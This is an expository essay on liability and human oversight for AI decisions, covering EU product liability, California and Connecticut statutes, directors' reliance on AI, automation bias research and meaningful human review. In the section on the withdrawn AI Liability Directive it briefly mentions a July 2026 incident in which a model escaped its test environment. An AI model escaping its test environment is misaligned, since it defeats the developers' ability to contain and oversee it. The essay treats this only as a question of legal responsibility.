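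The drafters also dealt with learning. Matthias's lift manufacturer could say that the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Under the directive, a court must take into account a product's ability to continue learning, and a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they sold the product, but not if it comes from software that is still within their control. Learning can even turn a system into a new product in law. If it changes the product substantially, the ten-year period for bringing claims starts again. (The executive who missed his meeting would still get nothing, because he wasn't injured and none of his property was damaged.)

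The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form where that is proportionate. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product is defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product plainly malfunctioned in ordinary use or broke a safety rule meant to prevent that type of harm.
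- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.

These presumptions shift much of the burden of a system's opacity to the manufacturer, which usually knows most about the system, though it can try to rebut each of them. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, courts should also be able to find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Where every copy of a model has the same weights, one successful claim could therefore help everyone harmed by that version.

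Opacity may help manufacturers defend themselves. They are not liable if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available would not have enabled anyone to discover the defect, and a developer might argue that nobody can find every fault in a large neural network. But testers can discover a defect without being able to explain it. They could have found that a hospital's model rated asthmatic patients as safe without knowing which weights were responsible. The defence should succeed only if no available test would have revealed the problem. Countries may also restrict the defence. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany generally keeps it.

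Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. When Reed Smith checked in late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and another 12 countries had drafts. The German parliament passed its law in October, as the governing coalition announced in *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

The directive would do little for our tenant. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses such as a refused benefit. If the eviction made her ill, she could claim for the illness, but she would have to persuade a court that a scoring program was "unsafe" because it misjudged who qualified.

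### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second European law might have helped her more. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to accompany the product rules and cover fault-based claims, including some that product liability does not cover. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have created a rebuttable presumption of causality and let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. A claimant who had proved that a company breached a duty of care would have found it easier to link that breach to the AI's output. The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally did so in October 2025.

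*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament in which Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that we hold its manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

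The charger example supports the directive Europe already has more than it supports a new one, since software makers will soon be liable for physical harm much as charger makers are. Kokalari's reply overlooks that the AI Act mainly regulates how companies build and run their systems, and that a fine paid to a regulator doesn't compensate anyone. The real gaps are financial loss of the kind our tenant suffered and harm during development. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that recent incidents have raised the question of who is responsible when a system causes harm in testing, before its commercial release. Under the existing directive, a manufacturer has a defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. That defence could cover an incident like the break-in of July 2026, when a model escaped from its test environment. Van Sparrentak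 wants a law that covers testing and development.

### Statutes against blaming the machine

American states have begun to bar defendants from blaming harm on an AI's autonomy. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025, created *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Under that section, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

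In tort law, if you leave a ladder outside and a burglar uses it to break into your neighbour's house, a court will often hold that the burglar's free choice broke the chain of causation between you and the loss. A company might want to make the same argument about an AI agent that chose to do something nobody had asked for. The argument would sound more plausible for agents that are better at making their own choices. California has barred defendants from making this argument about AI, though they can still make it about a person, because they may present evidence of someone else's fault.

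Defendants may also present evidence about causation and foreseeability, which limits the law's effect. A developer can't argue that the model acted by itself, but can argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. In *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that machine-learning systems can behave in ways their developers don't foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply rules based on foreseeability and blame. The final law leaves that problem to the courts. It prevents defendants from shifting blame to the machine, but does not guarantee that any person will be liable.

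The law defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", so the legislators recognised that autonomy comes in degrees. But the ban applies at every level, and a defendant can't treat even the most autonomous system as another person whose choice breaks the chain of causation. The legislators could impose the ban by deciding who should bear the risk, without having to show that machines differ from people in kind.

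The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), better known as SB 5, is narrower. Since 1 October 2026, an employer accused of discrimination has not been able to defend itself by saying that it used an automated tool. The law covers a tool only if it was a substantial factor in the decision, which means it meaningfully altered the outcome. An ordinary spreadsheet or calculator isn't covered unless it makes the decision or materially influences it.

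Employers never had a general right to blame their software for discrimination, so this sentence probably changes less than the next one, which allows a court or the state's human rights commission to consider evidence of anti-bias testing. They may look at how good, recent and broad the tests were, what the tests showed and how the employer responded. This helps a careful employer, but the evidence can also count against one that found a bias and did nothing. The focus is therefore on the employer's conduct, as in Hand's formula, rather than the software's motives. From October 2027, employers will also have to tell applicants in writing when such a tool will be a substantial factor in a decision about them. Only the state's attorney general can enforce that duty, so a rejected applicant can't sue over a missing notice.

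### Directors who rely on AI

Company directors often have to take risks, and courts are reluctant to punish them when a decision made in good faith turns out badly. Under the business judgment rule in section 93 of Germany's Stock Corporation Act, a director does not breach her duty if she could reasonably believe that she was acting on adequate information and for the company's benefit. Katja Langenbucher, a law professor in Frankfurt, has examined how such protection applies to directors who rely on AI.

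A director who relies on an AI system can be compared with one who takes expert advice. In its *ISION* decision of 2011, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a director who relies on legal advice must give the adviser all the relevant facts, choose someone independent and qualified, and check whether the answer is plausible. The first condition is fairly easy to meet with an AI system. Independence is more doubtful if the system's supplier profits from the advice. The plausibility check is the hardest, because a score of 0.81 without reasons gives the director nothing to examine. A language model would supply reasons, but the experiments on models' explanations cast doubt on whether those reasons produced the answer.

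She could instead check the model's record on past cases. That seems sensible for a forecast of next year's sales, which she can treat as information for a decision she still has to make. It is less adequate for deciding whether to close a factory, because there is no record of correct answers to check the model against.

Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from "any other person" with relevant expertise whom the company chose with reasonable care. An AI system isn't a person in law. A director who reads a forecast straight from a model may therefore be less well protected than one who receives the same forecast from an employee who ran it. She can still argue that using the model was reasonable, and if the employee added nothing, it is hard to see why his involvement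 should make much difference. The distinction depends on legal status, so it would remain even if the model's forecasts were better than any expert's.

### Which rules depend on a difference in kind

The table shows how much would change for each of these rules if machines turned out to differ from people in kind, meaning that they cannot have intentions or understanding.

| Rule | What a court has to establish | What changes if the difference is one of kind |
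|---|---|---|
| Negligence by an authority, user or developer | Whether a person left out a worthwhile precaution | Nothing, because the duty falls on people |
| Abbott's reasonable computer | Whether the machine's conduct would have been careless in a person | Little in principle, but the comparison is harder where machines make mistakes that people never make |
| Vicarious liability | Whether an employee committed a wrong | Nothing. Models fall outside the rule because they are not legal persons |
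| Offences and claims that require intent or knowledge | What somebody wanted or knew | A good deal. Courts must find the intent in a person, as in *Quoine*, or legislators must adopt an objective standard |
| EU product liability | Whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect | Nothing |
| California's section 1714.46 | Whether the defendant is liable, leaving aside the AI's autonomy | Nothing in the rule, but it becomes easier to justify treating an AI's choice differently from a burglar's |
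| Connecticut's SB 5 | Whether the employer discriminated, with or without a tool | Nothing |
| Directors' reliance on advice | Whether the director was well informed and checked the advice | Little. She can test a forecast, but could not treat the model's reasons as an adviser's judgement |

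## What a human reviewer can check

In version (c) of our tenant's refusal, an officer reads the file with the model's score of 0.81 on her screen and makes the final decision. Many laws on automated decisions rely on someone like her to catch the model's mistakes. How she should do that depends partly on whether the model's decision-making differs from hers in degree or in kind.

If AI decision-making differs from human judgement only in degree, a reviewer can supervise the model as she would a junior colleague. She reads his note on a claim, compares the facts with the file and checks whether the conclusion follows. She can also infer a good deal about his other work from one note. If he has wrongly counted a former partner's income, he has probably misunderstood the rule on joint income, so she can explain it and look for the same mistake elsewhere.

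If AI decision-making differs from human judgement in kind, a reviewer can still check the result, for example by phoning the tenant to ask who else lives in the home. But the reviewer can't retrace how the model reached it, or tell from one mistake where to expect the next. The authority then has to test the model on a large number of claims to find out how reliable it is.

A language model produces a note that looks like the junior's, and the officer can check every step. If the facts are right and the rule applies, the refusal is correct, even if the model arrived at it in some other way. But given the results of the experiments on explanations, the note is a poor guide to how the model will treat other claims. The scoring model gives her even less to check. A score of 0.81 means that about 19 in 100 such claimants do qualify, so finding that our tenant is one of them wouldn't show that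 anything is wrong with the model.

### Counting errors

Suppose the authority suspects that its model gets 7% of seasonal workers' claims wrong, compared with 5% of other people's. Investigators could take a random sample from each group, establish who really qualified and compare the error rates. Each sample would need roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

claims, where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The figure 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% if the groups do not really differ (5% significance). The figure 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power).

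| Error rates to tell apart | Claims needed from each group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 6% | about 8,100 |
| 5% and 7% | about 2,200 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 5% and 20% | about 70 |

An officer reading files one at a time could not see a difference of two percentage points between two groups' error rates. Even if she read 100 files from each group and spotted every mistake, there would be about a one-in-three chance that she found no more mistakes in the group with the higher error rate. With 1,000 seasonal workers a year, the authority would need more than two years to collect its sample.

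Large differences are much easier to find, but someone has to think to look for them. If the model refused every seasonal worker, a reviewer could discover this by reading a few dozen of those workers' files. A random sample of 100 claims would include only about one from a seasonal worker.

Statistical testing is just as necessary for people. Telling an officer with a 5% error rate from a colleague with 7% would also take about 2,200 claims from each, but if 100 officers share 100,000 claims a year, each handles only 1,000. A single audit of the model covers the system that decides all 100,000. The authority therefore has good reason to test its model statistically even if the model decides exactly as people do, though it may have to repeat the audit after each update.

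### When to overrule the model

In the earlier negligence example, the model was right on 95% of claims and the officer on 90%, so she lost accuracy by overruling it whenever she disagreed. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 14% of claims, made up of 9.5% where the model is right and 4.5% where the officer is right. A reviewer who always knew which of them was right would raise accuracy to 99.5%. To improve on the model, the officer has to be right in more than half of her overrides, so she needs some sign, beyond her own disagreement, that the model is wrong about the claim.

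Solove and Matsumi doubt that reviewers can manage this. They criticise what they call the Better Together Argument, the belief that people and machines decide better jointly than people do alone. In their view, human and machine decisions are so different that they are very hard to combine. They also cite the legal scholar Laurence Tribe's warning that easily quantified variables can dwarf those that are hard to measure. Our officer has a score of 0.81 on her screen and a letter about a violent partner in the file, and nobody has told her how to weigh the two.

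The differences between human and AI judgement make review worthwhile, because an officer can catch mistakes that the model would repeat. But she has to recognise when to step in.

### What people do with a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission), or to follow advice that other evidence contradicts (an error of commission). In a simulated flight task that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 1999, volunteers without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events, compared with 59% for volunteers whose aid did not flag those events.

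*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes similar behaviour among the police. Officers using live facial recognition in London thought the system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, the police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

American judges, by contrast, often override algorithmic recommendations to release defendants, according to Green, and are often harsher towards Black defendants than white ones with the same risk score. Dyevre finds no sign that judges rely too much on such tools, and reports that a sentencing tool in Virginia lost influence over time. Police officers may therefore need to rely less on algorithms and judges more, so a general warning about automation bias could make judges' decisions worse.

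The best evidence on judges comes from the first randomised field trial, which Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported in 2023. In some cases the judge received a risk assessment with a recommendation, and in others the judge decided without one. Dyevre gives the sample size as 1,891. Judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly between the two groups of cases. A later analysis by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues suggests one reason. The tool's recommendations alone had a higher error rate than the judges did without it, because it recommended cash bail too often. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how judges would use a tool that clearly outperformed them.

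In a 2023 experiment, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with or without an AI system's predictions, and with or without the patient's history. Seeing the patient's history improved the radiologists' diagnoses on average, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own opinions. They also treated the predictions as an independent second opinion, although both opinions came largely from the same image. The researchers concluded that unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, rather than to both.

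The reasons language models give don't necessarily make them easier to work with. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. Those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors with access to it gained very little from a system that was much better at the task.

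Doctors can also trust a language model too much. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, all trained in using AI. One group received correct advice from ChatGPT, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%. The doctors could reject the advice and knew about the technology's faults, but they still missed many of the errors.

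### When the combination helps

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. But where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better than either. People who are good at a task may also be better at recognising when to take advice on it.

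In a study of American bail judges by Victoria Angelova and colleagues, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the other 10% did better. According to Dyevre, the successful judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which hardly predicts misconduct. The study included only 62 judges, so these explanations are tentative.

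Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a model that scores reports of possible neglect or abuse. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They could look up the family's records and compare them with the score.

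A Swedish breast-screening trial used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each scan. Two radiologists normally read every scan. In the AI group, one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked. In results published in 2025, covering about 106,000 women, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 under ordinary screening. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and its rate of false alarms was about the same.

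These examples suggest that our officer should have information the model lacks, such as the tenant's letter and what the tenant tells her by phone, and that she should spend most of her time on the claims where the model is least reliable. If she sees only the same 300 variables, she will seldom have good grounds for overruling a model that combines them better than she does.

### A risk score at sentencing

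In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on the judge's discretion to justify the use of a secret algorithm in sentencing. Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors had linked to a drive-by shooting, denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges involving the car. The judge mentioned that the COMPAS risk tool rated him as high-risk and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he could not examine the tool's method, which its maker kept secret, and that the score was based on other people's behaviour.

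The court upheld the sentence. Solove and Matsumi report that it thought the tool gave the judge "more complete information". The court held that judges could use their discretion to decide how far a score suited a particular defendant, but could not use it to determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. It also required each score to come with written warnings that the method was secret, that the score described groups and not individuals, that some studies suggested it might overrate the risk from minority offenders, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

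A judge who reads these warnings knows that the score may be wrong, but not by how much. She cannot tell whether to lower a Black defendant's score by a tenth, lower it by half, or ignore it. She cannot work this out by thinking about the defendant, because it depends on how often the tool has been wrong about thousands of other people. The missing Wisconsin study would therefore have been more useful to her than the warning that no such study existed.

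### What counts as meaningful involvement

Green found three approaches in 41 policies on human oversight. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasised the discretion of the person using it, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". None of the seven defined the word precisely, but they suggested that the reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and consider all the other relevant information. Green argues that most reviewers can't do these things reliably, or that decisions don't improve when they do.

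Article 14 of the EU's AI Act belongs to the third group. It covers "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess who is entitled to benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, though the doctors in Pakistan show that awareness may not be enough. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

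These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit claims and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK's data protection regulation with Articles 22A to 22D, fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, the person affected must be able to get information about it, comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The law now generally allows these decisions unless they use sensitive data. Our authority could therefore send out refusals under version (b) with these safeguards, but if one of the 300 variables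 recorded a disability, the authority would have to meet stricter conditions.

These safeguards do not apply if an officer is meaningfully involved, as version (c) is supposed to ensure, so the authority has an incentive to describe any review as meaningful. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Inside Privacy reports that when the ICO applied this test to recruitment software, the evidence suggested that often no human was meaningfully involved, although many employers had described their tools as mere decision support. The ICO published a draft of its detailed guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), for consultation in March. Ministers can also make regulations specifying which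 types of involvement count as meaningful.

The Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are exempt from the rules on automation if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. An official who never uses that opportunity would seem to meet this test, but would have trouble satisfying the ICO.

An authority could test its reviews by placing 100 refusals that it knows to be wrong among the officers' normal work and counting how many they catch. This would give their success rate to within about ten percentage points. In the example of the £4 check, an officer had to catch 40% of mistakes for the check to pay for itself. If the officers caught only five of the 100, it would be hard to call their involvement meaningful, whatever formal powers they had.

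### The duty to inquire

An older rule of English administrative law may apply even when a person makes the final decision. In *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1976), a newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, although its predecessor had agreed to abolish them. The minister doubted that it could select the pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, and he ordered the council to carry out the old plan.

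The House of Lords ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself, and whether he had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether it was unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister also had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers' help.

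In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026), Samiul Huq argues that this duty should extend to the AI system itself when its output materially influences a decision. How much an official must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system. Before refusing our tenant largely because of her score, the authority might need to find out both where her former partner lives and how accurate the model is for people in similar circumstances.

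The duty is not demanding. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that authorities mostly decide for themselves how much to investigate. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The administrative lawyer Paul Craig doubts that this test is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where important rights are at risk. Huq thinks the test can cope, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more central information about that system becomes to a rational decision. Huq's view seems right for an authority that never tested its model, but it would be much harder to show that an authority had acted irrationally if its testing was reasonable but incomplete.

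In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal required checks of this kind under another duty, which obliges public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The force had scanned crowds with facial recognition but had never tried to satisfy itself that the software was free of racial or sex bias. It argued that an officer always checked a match before anyone acted on it. The court rejected this argument, partly because people also make mistakes in identifying faces. An officer can reject a bad match but can't tell from it whether the software produces more bad matches for Black women than for white men.

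### Judges checking AI summaries

On 9 October 2026, English judges published the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which allows AI to support judicial decisions but not to replace them. According to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*, AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. The statement requires the judge responsible to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and the judge "remains fully accountable" (quoted in Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*).

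The rule works better for some of the tasks the judges have tried than for others. If an AI tool transcribes a hearing, a judge can compare a doubtful sentence with the recording. If it writes a chronology, she can look up each date in the documents. A summary is harder to check, because the most serious mistake may be something it leaves out. The trial judgment in the war-crimes experiment was about 164,000 words long, which would take almost 11 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A judge won't find an omission by checking only the passages the summary mentions, and she saves little time if she reads the whole judgment. The pilots also examined how much human checking the tools needed, which may determine whether they are worth using for long documents.

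### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can act like the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the person nearest to it takes the blame, though they may have had little control over what it did. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

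In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to take over if something went wrong, but she had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking while the computer was driving, and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent operators from becoming complacent. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

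Vasquez was at fault, so she is not a pure example of Elish's idea. But Uber had given her the task of watching a machine that rarely needs help, which people are known to do badly, and had removed some of the safeguards for when she failed.

A benefits officer can be in a similar position and be less to blame for it. Suppose the authority gives her 200 refusals to approve in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. She has two and a quarter minutes for each, which is not enough to phone anyone. If our tenant's refusal is wrong, the officer's name is on it, and her managers can say that a trained person with full authority to overrule the model approved it. Green thinks oversight policies encourage this, because they let agencies and vendors shift blame for an algorithm's faults to the staff who operate it.

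Organisations that buy AI can be in this position too. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of British MPs and peers, concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to whoever uses their systems. Users often have fewer resources and are not best placed to identify the risks. The committee thinks that those best able to prevent harm should be responsible for preventing it. By that standard, the developer should have to test the model on different groups of claimants, and the authority should answer for a workload that leaves its officers no time to check anything.

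Green would require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the explanation. For our authority, the evidence could include the test with 100 planted mistakes, carried out at officers' real working speed. If officers caught hardly any, the authority would have to give them more time, use a better model or go back to deciding claims without one.
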